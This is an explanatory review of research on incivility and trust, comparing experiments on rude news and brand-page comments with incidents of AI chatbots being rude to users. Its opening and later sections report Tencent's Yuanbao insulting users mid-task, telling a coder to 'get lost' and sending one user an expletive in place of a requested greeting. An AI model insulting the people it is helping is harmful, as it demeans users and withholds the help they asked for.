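# Toxic chatbot replies and user trust, compared with uncivil comments and attitudes to a product

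## Incivility, toxicity and trust in comments and chatbots

Incivility is disrespectful expression, such as insults, name-calling, profanity and personal attacks. Communication researchers have studied it online for more than two decades, often in the comments that readers post under news articles. Some have run experiments to test whether rude comments lower people's opinion of the product under discussion, the site that hosts the comments or the brands shown beside them. When an AI chatbot is rude, the offending text comes from the product itself. How well the evidence about comments predicts users' reactions to a rude chatbot depends on what the two situations have in common, and on whether researchers in the two fields mean the same things by "uncivil", "toxic" and "trust", which they often don't.

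### Two cases

Suppose a woman reads a newspaper article about a new vacuum cleaner, and in the comments two strangers are calling each other idiots. The insults aren't aimed at her, and the newspaper didn't write them, though it chose to have a comment section and to leave those comments up.

In China in January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, an AI chatbot that Tencent has built into its messaging app WeChat, to debug and change some code. According to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026), the user reported hostile replies twice within two hours, including "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?", and said the prompts had contained nothing offensive. Tencent apologised, blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and said it had found no evidence in its logs that a human had written the replies. It apologised again in February. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool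 Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) describes a man in Xi'an who wanted a New Year image and, after several rounds of changes, got an expletive about his mother in place of the greeting.

The cases differ in who wrote the rude text and in whom it targeted. The newspaper reader is a bystander, while the coder was insulted directly, in the middle of a task, with nobody else in the conversation. If users react more strongly to a rude assistant than readers do to rude comments, either difference could explain it. Mixed cases, such as a commenter insulting a reader who replies or a chatbot being rude about a third person, could separate the two explanations.

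### Incivility and toxicity

Scholars define incivility in several ways. *The "Nasty Effect"* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014) calls it "a manner of offensive discussion that impedes the democratic ideal of deliberation". Its experiment found that uncivil blog comments polarised readers' views of the risks of nanotechnology. The definition suits public debate but fits chatbots badly. When Yuanbao told a user to get lost, for example, there was no deliberation to impede. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (Kim, Guess and colleagues) uses a definition that fits chatbots better: disrespect for someone, in the form of insults, profanity, name-calling, personal attacks, or racist, sexist and xenophobic terms. Other scholars reserve the word for stereotyping and threats to democracy, and count swearing only as bad manners.

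To measure incivility by hand, researchers define it, train people to apply the definition to a sample of comments and check how often those people agree. The counts depend heavily on the definition. Kim and colleagues cite one study that found about one in five comments on a newspaper's website uncivil, and another that found about 30% of messages in Usenet newsgroups "uncivil or impolite". Because the two studies defined incivility differently, we can't tell from these figures which place was ruder.

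Coding rules for chatbot replies tend to mishandle profanity. In August 2026, Graham Barlow described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* a casual chat in which ChatGPT used the f-word, unprompted, to stress how awful a fictional character's actions were. It caught Barlow off guard, but it was not an attack on the user. A coder working from a list of swear words would still put it in the same category as the Xi'an greeting.

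Toxicity is the machine-learning counterpart of incivility. It refers to text that a classifier or human rater judges rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The term's usual meaning comes from Perspective, a free classifier that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, people label a large number of comments, and the software then scores a new comment from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles those they called toxic or likely to make someone leave.

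Kim and colleagues needed an automated tool like Perspective because they had 6,485,910 Facebook comments. They say that comments scoring below 0.2 contain no uncivil remarks, those around 0.5 are often quite rude and inflammatory, and those above 0.8 tend to be extremely disrespectful. They found that the scores correlated strongly with crowd workers' judgements and with results from a dictionary of uncivil words. They treat "toxicity" and "incivility" as synonyms, which seems reasonable for Facebook comments.

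Perspective is a less reliable measure of incivility outside Facebook comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the classifier. It cites a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score, measured against human coding of political incivility, was at most 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the classifier catches; 1 is perfect.) This result and the better one for Facebook comments are probably both right, because Perspective learned partly from reader comments at the *New York Times*, which resemble Facebook comments more than they resemble politicians' tweets.

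Hartmann and colleagues make three further criticisms that bear on chatbots:

- The public definition requires a comment to be rude and also likely to make people leave. The labelling instructions let raters mark a comment toxic for either reason alone. So a high score doesn't mean that anybody expected a reader to go, and the premise itself is in dispute, since some toxic content keeps people on a site.
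- Perspective scores a text in isolation, without the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation. "Can't you debug it yourself?" contains no rude word. It is an insult because an assistant sent it to someone who had just asked for help with debugging.
- The numbers have no fixed unit. Kim and colleagues read a score as the predicted share of raters who would call the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues deny that it tracks agreement among raters at all, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial half-toxic, half-clean dataset. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

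These problems matter here because 61 of the papers in the review used Perspective to evaluate language models. A toxicity score for a chatbot's output measures how much the text resembles comments that raters disliked, not how users react to it. Users also differ in what they consider toxic. In the survey of 17,280 people behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Researchers will also soon need another tool, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day.

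### Tone and valence

Tone is how rudely a comment makes its point. Valence is whether the point is for or against the product or article. The two vary independently, as four possible comments on the vacuum cleaner show:

| | For the product | Against the product |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | "I've had mine a year and it still works perfectly." | "Mine lost suction after two months, so I sent it back." |
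| Uncivil | "Best one I've owned, and if you can't work it you're an idiot." | "Only a moron would buy this junk." |

An experiment that compares a rude, critical comment with one that is neither rude nor critical cannot show whether readers disliked the insult or believed the complaint. Naab, Heinbach and colleagues (2020), in *Comments and credibility*, found that critical comments can make a news article less believable, depending on whether the comment has Likes, and that a reply from another user who counters the criticism can repair the harm. *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement* (2024) reports a survey experiment that separated incivility from disagreement in news comments. Readers felt more anger and anxiety after incivility, even when it came without disagreement.

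A chatbot's reply to a coding request usually has no valence in this sense, because it is neither for nor against a product. However, its tone can be confounded with whether it helps. An assistant can fix a bug rudely or decline politely. By the user's account, Yuanbao rudely told the user to do the work alone, so any loss of trust could have come from the lack of help as easily as from the insult. A good experiment on rude assistants has to hold the quality of the answer constant, as a good experiment on comments holds valence constant.

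### Trust and its neighbours

Trust is the willingness to rely on a person, product or organisation. Researchers commonly trace it to the perceptions that the other party can do the job (ability), means well (good will) and keeps to acceptable principles such as honesty (integrity). Researchers ask users what they perceive, so the measurement doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can actually mean well.

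An insult most directly affects trust in a chatbot's good will. It may not affect trust in its ability, just as a sarcastic colleague can still write good code. But Tencent described the insult as an output anomaly, which would make it a malfunction. A user who accepts that explanation has less reason to feel slighted and more reason to wonder what else the model gets wrong.

Credibility is narrower than trust. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, define it as believability and divide it into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise corresponds to ability, and their account of trustworthiness (well-intentioned, truthful, unbiased) covers good will and integrity. Credibility and trust therefore have nearly the same components, but people can believe an assistant without being willing to rely on it. Someone may believe that an assistant's code works and still refuse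 to paste customer records into the chat. Most comment studies measure the credibility of an article or trust in an outlet, so applying their results to assistants usually also requires inferring what people are willing to rely on from what they believe.

Liking, satisfaction and continued use are often used in place of trust. Liking is a feeling towards the product, and people can like a chatbot for its jokes without relying on it. Satisfaction is a judgement of how well an experience met expectations. Continued use is behaviour, and it can persist after liking and satisfaction have gone. Someone may keep using Yuanbao, for example, because it is inside an app they open every day. Tseng and Fogg report a study in which users did not dismiss a car navigation system with error rates as high as 30%, and suggest that a cash machine with a similar rate would lose its users completely. They also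 note that people who stop believing a computer product are likely to stop using it, which leaves the product no chance to recover. A survey of current users will therefore miss many of the people whose trust fell furthest.

### What people judge

Reading something rude can make a person think less of the message, its author, the product or host (the site, outlet or platform where other people's comments appear), the company behind that product or host, or the whole category it belongs to. Spillover is the transfer of a judgement from one of these to another.

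| Target | Insults under the article | Insults from Yuanbao |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The comment | The reply |
| Author | A stranger | Yuanbao |
| Product or host | The vacuum cleaner, or the newspaper's site | Yuanbao |
| Company | The manufacturer, or the publisher | Tencent |
| Category | Vacuum cleaners, or news sites | AI chatbots |

An uncivil comment harms attitudes to a product only if readers extend their judgement of the commenter to the product, and they may well blame only the commenter. When Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao writes a toxic reply, the product is itself the author, so users can lose trust in it directly, and spillover would mean losing trust in Tencent too. Some people on Chinese social media suspected that a human had written Yuanbao's replies, and users may blame the company or themselves instead of the chatbot, but a toxic reply is still more directly connected to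 the product than a stranger's comment is.

People form expectations of a product from its category before they try it. Tseng and Fogg call this presumed credibility, and give the example of a car salesperson whom customers distrust on sight. A rude reply from one chatbot might lower the presumed credibility of other chatbots, including those from rival companies.

### How to read an effect size

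Studies of comments and of chatbots use different questionnaires, so comparing them requires a common unit. An effect size is a standardised measure of how large a difference is. Suppose 400 people rate their trust in a news site from 1 to 7. The 200 who saw civil comments average 5.0, the 200 who saw uncivil ones average 4.7, and the standard deviation (the typical spread of ratings within a group) is 1.5. The effect size is the gap divided by the spread:

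(5.0 − 4.7) / 1.5 = 0.2

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' mean ratings divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose incivility lowers ratings by g, and one person is drawn at random from each group. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the person who saw incivility gives the lower rating with probability Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is about 56% for g = 0.2 and 64% for g = 0.5. *It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) tabulates the same figures. With no effect, the probability would be 50%. Some studies report a correlation, r, instead. For two groups of equal size, r² = g²/(4 + g²), so a g of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 0.10, and a g of 0.5 to an r of 0.24.

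By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is "small" and 0.5 is "medium". Coe cites a comparison with height, in which 0.2 is roughly the difference between 15- and 16-year-old girls in the United States, and 0.5 the difference between 14- and 18-year-olds. He also cites the objection that such labels mean little without considering the costs and benefits of what is being studied. With 200 people in each group, a measured effect of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.4, so a small effect is barely distinguishable from none in a study of that size.

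The bell-curve assumption may not hold for reactions to insults. An average drop of 0.3 points could mean that everyone trusts the site slightly less, or that nine people in ten trust it as much as before and the tenth dropped by three points. The second case is a different problem for a company that fears losing customers. An effect size from an experiment also describes only the people who saw the rude text. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao each day and only a few have publicly reported an insult, so even a very large effect on those few would hardly change average trust in the product, unless press coverage spread the story to everyone else.

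## Experiments on uncivil comments and attitudes to a product or brand

Researchers who study rude comments have asked people to judge the product or technology under discussion, the brand on whose page customers were quarrelling, or a brand whose advert appeared beside offensive material. Separate experiments deal with news outlets that host comments. Several of the studies cited on this subject, including those with the largest reported effects, did not vary rudeness.

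### The technology under discussion

The best-known experiment is the "nasty effect" study by Anderson and colleagues. Its subject was nanosilver, which consists of silver particles small enough to have unusual properties. With a science writer's help, the researchers wrote a blog post that gave equal weight to the benefits of nanosilver, such as killing bacteria, and to its risks, such as contaminating water. Brossard and Scheufele (2013), in *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories*, describe what happened next. They and their colleagues had 1,183 people read the post and then a set of comments, supposedly from other readers. Half the participants saw civil comments and half saw rude ones. (A press release, the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Trolls win* (2013), gives the sample as 2,338 Americans, without explaining the difference.)

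Both sets of comments were the same length and contained the same mixture of enthusiasm and worry, but the rude set also had epithets and curse words. This changed the tone while holding the valence constant. One rude commenter told anyone who couldn't see the benefits "you're an idiot", and another called people stupid if they weren't thinking of the fish. Participants then answered questions about the technology, including how risky they thought it was.

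Rude comments polarised readers' views of the risks of nanotechnology along lines of religiosity and prior support for the technology. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, name-calling could raise or lower the perceived risk, depending on the reader's earlier view. Highly religious readers were more likely than less religious ones to see nanotechnology as risky after reading rude comments.

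A simple equation shows why polarisation and a general fall in attitudes are different results:

risk = a + b·R + c·S + d·R·S

Here R is 1 for people who saw rude comments and 0 for people who saw civil ones, and S is +1 for supporters of the technology and −1 for opponents. If there are as many supporters as opponents, b is the average change that rudeness causes, and d is how far it pushes the two camps apart. Take some invented ratings of risk on a ten-point scale, with a = 5, b = 0, c = −1 and d = −1:

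| | Civil comments | Rude comments |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4 | 3 |
| Opponents | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The gap between the camps has doubled, but the average hasn't moved. A company that tracked only its average rating would conclude that the comments had no effect. The nasty effect is a claim about d, and a company can learn very little about b from it.

Some accounts of the study, including the researchers' own, simplify this finding. Brossard and Scheufele wrote that a personal attack in a comment was enough to make participants think the technology's downside was greater than they had previously thought. In the radio interview reproduced in WFDD's *Nasty Effect How Comments Color Comprehension*, Brossard said that people who saw the rude comments "became more against the technology". Both statements describe a general loss of support. Anyone who cites the study as proof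 that rude comments turn readers against a product is relying on this simpler version.

The simpler version may have spread more widely than the actual finding. In *Societal Implications* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues credit the study with influencing the comment policies of science news organisations such as *Popular Science*. A publisher could reasonably worry about polarisation too, but that is different from losing readers' goodwill towards science in general.

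Anderson and colleagues chose nanotechnology because most people knew little about it. People who know little about a subject tend to judge it by mental shortcuts, such as their religious values. The researchers expected hostile comments to polarise readers by making them rely more on those values and less on the information in front of them. They also thought that familiarity with the subject might weaken this effect.

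Another explanation fits the same result. The comments insulted anyone who failed to see the benefits, or anyone who failed to see the risks. The enthusiasts were therefore calling sceptical readers idiots, and those readers may have become more sceptical out of annoyance. If so, the participants were not quite bystanders, and the experiment is a little closer to a chatbot insulting its user than it first appears. Separating the two explanations would require another version in which the commenters insult only each other.

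The result for religiosity also needs some caution, because the researchers could randomly assign people to read rude or civil comments but couldn't randomly assign how religious they were. Religious and less religious readers also differ in other ways, such as how much they defer to scientists, and any of these differences could explain why they react differently to rudeness.

The study measured views of the topic under discussion, but that topic was a technology, not a product people could buy. Anderson and colleagues note that more than 1,300 consumer products contained nanotechnology, so perceived risk could matter commercially, but participants did not rate a brand or decide whether to buy anything. Someone who thinks nanosilver is slightly risky may still wear antibacterial socks. The insults were also mild. Brossard called them "quite tame" in the WFDD interview and took this as a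 reason to expect worse effects from real comments. That is possible, but readers may also dismiss an extreme commenter more easily than a mildly rude one.

A German-language replication at the University of Zurich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020) ("Is there a 'nasty effect'?"), had a different result. The researchers surveyed 162 people online and randomly assigned each to read about nanotechnology or nuclear power. They found no nasty effect for nanotechnology, but they did find one for nuclear power that depended on people's prior attitudes.

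This is weak evidence against the original because the sample was so small. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 40 read each combination of technology and tone. The 95% confidence interval around a simple difference between two such groups extends about 0.44 standard deviations either way. Testing for polarisation also requires comparing supporters with opponents. If each group of 40 contains 20 of each, the margin on the difference between their reactions doubles to nearly 0.9. The same calculation with 1,183 people gives a margin of about 0.23. The Zurich study could easily have missed an effect that the American one could detect.

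The positive result for nuclear power is equally fragile, for the same reason. If it is real, it counts against the mental-shortcut explanation, because people know far more about nuclear power than about nanosilver, and under that explanation familiarity should weaken the effect. It fits the annoyance explanation somewhat better, because many people have a settled position on nuclear power and are more likely to take it personally when a stranger calls everyone on their side stupid.

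### Critical comments and rude comments

There is much more evidence on the effects of comments being for or against something. In the meta-analysis *Are online users influenced by what other users say?*, Chen and Xia (2024) took a weighted average of the effects in separate experiments where some people read mostly positive comments and others read mostly negative ones. Positive comments agreed with the original post, article or advert, and negative comments opposed it. The table gives the three results that matter most for a company. The equivalent g comes from the formula for two groups of equal size.

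| Outcome | r (95% interval) | Equivalent g | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the original message | .22 (.16 to .29) | 0.45 | 10 |
| Beliefs and attitudes about the subject | .29 (.17 to .39) | 0.61 | 31 |
| Behaviour and intentions | .09 (.03 to .14) | 0.18 | 13 |

By the usual conventions, the first two effects are about medium and the third is small, so comments change what people think more than what they intend to do. The same pattern appears within single experiments. In Lee, Phua and Wu's (2020) experiment on a health brand's Facebook marketing, which Chen and Xia include, the valence of just two comments correlated at .68 with trust in the brand and attitudes to it, but at only .15 with the intention to buy. In Kuttschreuter and Hilverda's (2019) experiment, comments about food made with nanotechnology correlated at .18 with beliefs and attitudes and at .09 with willingness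 to buy.

Correlations for beliefs and attitudes range from −.09, in a small study of e-cigarettes, to .72, in a master's thesis on attitudes to a brand. Chen and Xia estimate that 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average of .29 is a poor prediction for any particular product. Results vary even among studies of companies. An experiment with 102 participants on a firm's social responsibility videos found a correlation of only .04 between uncivil comments and the firm's credibility and people's attitudes to its responsibility.

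These figures don't isolate the harm that toxic comments do to a brand, although they come from dozens of experiments and the nasty effect comes from one. They measure the effect of valence, meaning whether a comment is positive or negative, regardless of its tone. A polite complaint that a vacuum cleaner lost suction counts as negative too, and it gives readers a reason not to buy, which an insult usually doesn't. Chen and Xia did not separate civil from uncivil comments, and they say the combined effect of valence and civility still needs to be explored.

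Some of the negative comments in these experiments were probably also rude. Chen and Xia describe the negative comments in one study, on an anti-marijuana advert, as "derisive". The comments had a correlation of .32 with people's evaluation of the advert, but it is unknown how much of that was due to the derision. If the experimenters often made their critical comments ruder than their favourable ones, an unknown part of the average effect of valence is due to tone.

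The experiment also has no neutral condition. It compares people who read praise with people who read criticism, so the difference between them combines the benefit of praise with the harm of criticism. If positive comments raise a product's rating by 0.3 standard deviations and negative ones lower it by the same amount, the measured difference is 0.6, which is twice the harm from the negative comments. A company that wants to know what it would gain by removing hostile comments needs to compare them with neutral comments or none.

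Chen and Xia suggest that when a comment is uncivil, it might matter less whether the comment is positive or negative, because readers become angry with the commenter or see the commenter as hostile. If they are right, "Only a moron would buy this junk" could hurt readers' attitudes to a vacuum cleaner less than a polite complaint about its suction, which readers would be more likely to take as the experience of someone who had owned it.

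Their separate results for one-sided and mixed comments help in interpreting the nasty effect. When all the comments pointed the same way, their correlation with beliefs and attitudes was .38. When the comments were mixed, it was .14, with an interval that includes zero (−.04 to .32). For behaviour and intentions, the correlations were .15 for one-sided comments and .02 for mixed ones. Anderson and colleagues used mixed comments in both versions of their experiment, so neither group could be swayed by one-sided opinion. Real comments on a bad product are rarely so balanced, and whether they are positive or negative will often matter more than whether they are civil.

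### The brand that hosts the argument

Many companies run pages on Facebook and other social media where customers talk to each other and sometimes insult each other. The brand hosts these arguments and is often their subject, because a typical quarrel starts when one customer complains and another attacks the complainer.

The American Marketing Association's *Schadenfreude and Sympathy* gives the example of a customer who ordered a large mocha, received a coffee without the mocha, and called it an "epic fail" on the brand's page. Another customer replied that the complainer sounded like a 12-year-old and asked whether their life was so empty that this counted as a failure. The reply favored the brand because it belittled a complaint against the company.

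The article summarises three studies by Bacile, Elmadag and colleagues. They first analysed real exchanges on companies' social media channels to see how often customers mocked someone who had complained. They then tested how this mockery affects onlookers. Onlookers who see the attacker enjoying someone else's misfortune feel sympathy for the victim, which reduces their intention to buy from the company.

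The insult did more harm when it came from a loyal customer than when it came from a troll (someone who posts to provoke people), and it produced more sympathy for the victim. Onlookers may expect nastiness from trolls and discount it. Or they may see a loyal customer as partly representing the brand, and so give the brand some of the blame. If the second explanation is right, a company should suffer most when the rude words come from its own product, such as a chatbot. The finding about loyal customers is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because a loyal customer differs from a troll in more than closeness to the brand.

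An insult can also drive away customers it wasn't aimed at, because they sympathize with the person insulted. A chatbot normally insults its user in private. But once the user posts a screenshot, as the Yuanbao users did, everyone who sees it is in the same position as these onlookers.

In their third study, Bacile, Elmadag and colleagues varied how the firm responded. The harm that sympathy did to purchase intentions depended on whether and how the firm addressed the exchange. According to the American Marketing Association, a firm should denounce the mockery even when it comes from a loyal customer defending the firm. If the firm ignores the attack or agrees with it, onlookers may turn against the firm.

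Dineva, Daunt and Bacile (2025), in *Communication accommodation for de-escalating consumer tensions in online brand communities*, ran three more experiments on what a brand should do. Their scenarios had two parties, an antagonist who attacks the brand and an advocate who defends it. The researchers borrowed three strategies from a theory of how people adjust their speech to each other:

- Convergence means moving closer to the advocate, for example by thanking or supporting them.
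- Divergence means moving away from the antagonist, for example by rejecting their aggression or removing them from the page.
- Maintenance means carrying on as before, which in practice means leaving the quarrel alone.

Divergence calmed the conflict best, especially when the brand removed the antagonist. Convergence did more to make the brand seem warm. The researchers advise against maintenance for brands that want to seem warm.

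One set of experiments recommends rebuking a loyal customer and the other finds benefits in supporting one, probably because the loyal customer is the aggressor in only one of them. In the coffee example, the loyal customer attacks a complainer. Dineva and colleagues studied an advocate facing someone who was hostile to the brand. In both cases, the brand does better when it takes the side that onlookers are likely to think is in the right.

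Dineva and colleagues also review earlier research on how conflicts affect customers, who may withdraw from each other and from the brand, and enjoy the community less. Onlookers think the brand is better at calming a quarrel than other users are, including those with a "Top fan" badge, and they expect it to act because it runs the page. The brand is less responsible for an insult than the person who wrote it, but it still has some responsibility as the host.

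A company with a rude chatbot has fewer of these options. Tencent could side with the user against its chatbot, Yuanbao, and in effect did so by apologising, but it could not ban Yuanbao without withdrawing its own product.

These experiments are limited as tests of incivility. Comparing a loyal customer with a troll shows which insult is worse, but not how much harm an insult does compared with a polite disagreement. The scenario also includes a complaint, and a missing mocha is itself a reason to think less of a coffee shop. A researcher could isolate the effect of the insult by showing everyone the same complaint, followed by either a rude reply or a civil one that makes the same point.

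### The brand beside offensive content

An advertiser has even less connection with the offensive words, because its advert appears beside them by accident. Marketers call efforts to prevent this "brand safety". In 2017 *The Times* found adverts for hundreds of brands, including Waitrose and Mercedes-Benz, alongside material from ISIS sympathisers and white supremacists. Several large companies suspended their digital advertising in response.

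The marketing newsletter Science Says reports in *Keep your ads away from toxic content* that people view a brand up to 19% more negatively when its adverts appear next to unsafe or objectionable material. The figure comes from an experiment in *Brands in Unsafe Places* (Grewal, Vana and Stephen, 2025), in which 299 people saw a screenshot of a Twitter feed containing a real AT&T advert. For half of them, the post above the advert was about recent antisemitic behaviour in the United States, and for the other half it was about Hanukkah. Participants then rated AT&T from 1 to 7 on five statements, such as whether they would consider buying from the brand. The average rating was 4.80 below the Hanukkah post and 3.90 below the post about antisemitism. The difference of 0.90 is 18.75% of 4.80, which the newsletter rounds up to 19%.

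Describing this result as a percentage is misleading because the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. If the researchers had labelled the same seven points from 0 to 6, the averages would have been 3.80 and 2.90, a fall of 24%. With labels from −3 to +3, they would have been 0.80 and −0.10, a fall of more than 100%. The standardised effect is g = 0.70 whichever labels are used, which is fairly large for a single screenshot. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the antisemitism post would give AT&T the lower rating about 69% of the time.

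The phrase "up to" is also wrong. The table lists comparisons from seven of the experiments by Grewal and colleagues, with effect sizes calculated from their means and standard deviations.

| Advertiser | Unsafe material | Comparison | Average ratings | Fall | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clothing brand | Post on vaping and health | No post | 3.78 v. 4.25 | 11% | 0.39 |
| AT&T | Post on antisemitism | Post on Hanukkah | 3.90 v. 4.80 | 19% | 0.70 |
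| Nissan, with Disney | Video by a former Ku Klux Klan leader | Advert alone | 3.70 v. 4.53 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Invented clothing brand | Video on vaping at children's concerts | Video on a coffee shop | 3.42 v. 4.15 | 18% | 0.57 |
| Nissan, with Disney | The same Klan leader's video | Advert alone | 3.80 v. 4.49 | 15% | 0.47 |
| Invented family restaurant | Video on cannabis | White-noise video | 4.25 v. 4.69 | 9% | 0.33 |
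| Less trusted real brands | Unsafe video | Safe video | 2.99 v. 4.42 | 32% | 0.99 |
| Highly trusted real brands | Unsafe video | Safe video | 3.62 v. 4.49 | 19% | 0.61 |

The largest fall was 32%, for brands that the public already distrusted. Brands with a good reputation lost less, although people rated both kinds almost equally beside safe videos. The newsletter's figure is therefore neither an upper limit nor typical. A g of about 0.3 to 0.7 describes these comparisons better, with a worse outcome for distrusted brands.

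None of these experiments tested the effect of rude language itself. A post about antisemitism differs from one about Hanukkah in subject and mood as well as offensiveness, and a post about vaping and health may not be uncivil at all. Because the material was mostly about hatred or drugs, the results are a poor guide to what happens when an advert appears above two strangers insulting each other.

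One of the experiments rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any unpleasant material spoils an advert. Grewal and colleagues showed some people the Nissan advert in a video by David Duke, the former Klan leader, and others the same advert in a sombre video about racism in medicine and the deaths of mothers. The sombre video made people feel worse than the advert alone did, but they rated Nissan almost the same (4.47 against 4.49). Only the Duke video harmed the brand, so people seem to react to something objectionable in the material, and not just to a bad mood.

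The advertiser's image may matter too. The video about cannabis lowered ratings of a restaurant that advertised itself to families, but made almost no difference to ratings of one that advertised "Midnight Munchies" to young adults (4.21 against 4.26). This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant for overall ratings (p = .104) and only narrowly significant for trust (p = .041).

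Grewal and colleagues argue that offensive surroundings harm a brand by reducing trust in it. Trust did fall in these experiments. For AT&T, agreement that the brand was trustworthy dropped from 4.90 to 4.03. But the evidence that lower trust caused the lower ratings is weaker than their analysis suggests. Participants rated the single statement about trust in the same block of questions as the statements about liking and buying. People annoyed with a company will probably mark it down on all of them, so it is hard to determine statistically which answer caused the others.

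Their results on blame are more useful here. In the second experiment with the clothing brand, they asked participants how responsible the brand, the website and the algorithm were for where the advert appeared. The unsafe video lowered ratings of the brand but did not significantly change any of these answers. It seems people can think worse of a brand without deciding that it did anything wrong. If so, a company would gain little by explaining that an algorithm had placed the advert.

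Reports of an incident can apparently do as much damage to a brand as the incident itself. In the first Nissan experiment, participants who only read a description of the advert appearing in Duke's video rated Nissan at 3.73, against 3.70 for those who saw the screenshot. This suggests that news coverage of a rude chatbot could affect people who have never used it. But these participants rated Nissan straight after reading the description, while people who see such a story in the news have usually forgotten the details by the time they buy a car.

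The evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. Grewal and colleagues collected 6.7 million tweets that mentioned 86 brands in the week before and the week after such an incident. A program scored how positive each tweet was, from −1 to +1. Scores fell after the incidents, by 0.003 over three days and 0.011 over six, but in a sample this large even a trivial difference is statistically significant. A separate measure of the trust expressed in the tweets also fell, but the drop was no longer detectable over the full seven days.

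The researchers treat these results as descriptive. A further reason to do so is that tweets about an incident will often contain words such as "racist" and "Nazi", which a program is likely to score as negative even when the writer thinks no worse of the brand. But a tiny average change could still hide a strong reaction among the few who had heard of the incident. Earlier research on adverts shown before videos is also mixed, and a 2018 study by Bellman and colleagues found no effect of controversial content.

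A quick reply from the brand appears to help. In another experiment by Grewal and colleagues, 559 people learned of an unsafe placement and how the brand responded. The brand's average rating was 4.77 with an immediate response, 4.59 with one soon afterwards, 4.33 with one weeks later and 4.04 among people who heard of no response. The difference between an immediate response and none is equivalent to a g of about 0.5, similar in size to the harm in the other experiments.

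These figures are ratings of the brand overall, although Science Says presents them as increases in trust. Science Says also reports that a response reverses the damage, but the experiment can't show whether ratings returned to normal because every participant had learned of the unsafe placement. The brand was also apologising for appearing next to someone else's material, whereas Tencent had to apologise for what its own product had written, which customers may find harder to forgive.

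## Experiments on uncivil comments and trust in the host site

A news site has more control over the comments under its articles than an advertiser has over the post above its advert. To test whether readers hold the site responsible for the comments, researchers show people the same article with different ones and ask them to rate the article, the journalist or the outlet.

### First comments and overall tone

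In *Toxic atmosphere effect*, Masullo, Tenenboim and Lu (2021) tested whether rude comments under a story make the entire outlet seem less credible, even when no commenter attacks the outlet. They also tested the common newsroom advice that a journalist should post the first comment to set a good tone.

Researchers at a University of Texas centre ran two experiments, with 520 and 1,056 people, to test whether uncivil comments affect trust in the news site that hosts them. According to News Co/Lab's *Conflict in the comment section can hurt a news site's credibility* (2019), they took real comments from news sites and added profanity, name-calling and words in capital letters. Another 1,146 people rated how uncivil the comments were. Participants in the first experiment came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They read two stories with four comments each, and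 the comments were all civil, all uncivil or a mixture. The second experiment used a survey panel that resembled American internet users more closely. Deaven, who works at the centre, adds that everyone saw comments from both sides of the issue, so readers were reacting to the comments' tone and not to which side they took.

People who read uncivil comments thought the outlet less credible. The effect depended on whether most of the comments were uncivil, and their order made almost no difference. A journalist's polite first comment is therefore unlikely to protect an outlet's credibility if most of the other comments are rude.

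If users judged an assistant by its overall tone in the same way, one rude reply in a long, polite conversation would reduce their trust in it only slightly. But Yuanbao wrote both its polite replies and its insults, so one insult may affect how users see the rest of a conversation more than one rude stranger affects how readers see a comment thread.

News Co/Lab also reports that readers tolerated some incivility, and that ratings of the site fell when at least 75% of the comments were uncivil. This may not be a real threshold. The harm could grow steadily with each uncivil comment, but only become large enough to detect in these experiments at 75%. If a half-uncivil thread does half the damage of a wholly uncivil one, for example, detecting its effect takes about four times as many people.

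*User comments as news quality* (Lu, Liang and Masullo, 2023) tested whether ratings of a news story's quality change with the number of uncivil comments below it. In the study, 291 Americans each read four Associated Press stories, each followed by five comments, of which between one and four were uncivil. On a five-point scale, the average quality rating was 3.55 with one uncivil comment, 3.45 with two, 3.35 with three and 3.25 with four. The drop from one uncivil comment to four is about 0.29 standard deviations. The steps are even because the researchers fitted a straight line to the four conditions, so they don't show that the decline was steady.

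They conclude, on weaker evidence, that one uncivil comment in five is enough to lower people's view of the news. Before the experiment, the participants who knew AP rated its news in general at 3.82 on average, and afterwards they rated the four stories at 3.40. Nobody read those stories with only civil comments, or with none, so people may have liked them less than AP's usual work regardless of the comments.

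The harm may also look larger than it was because of the questions. Two of the five statements were that the story "does not insult or discriminate" and that it is harmless for children. A reader who saw swearing at the bottom of the page could disagree with both and still think the journalism was good.

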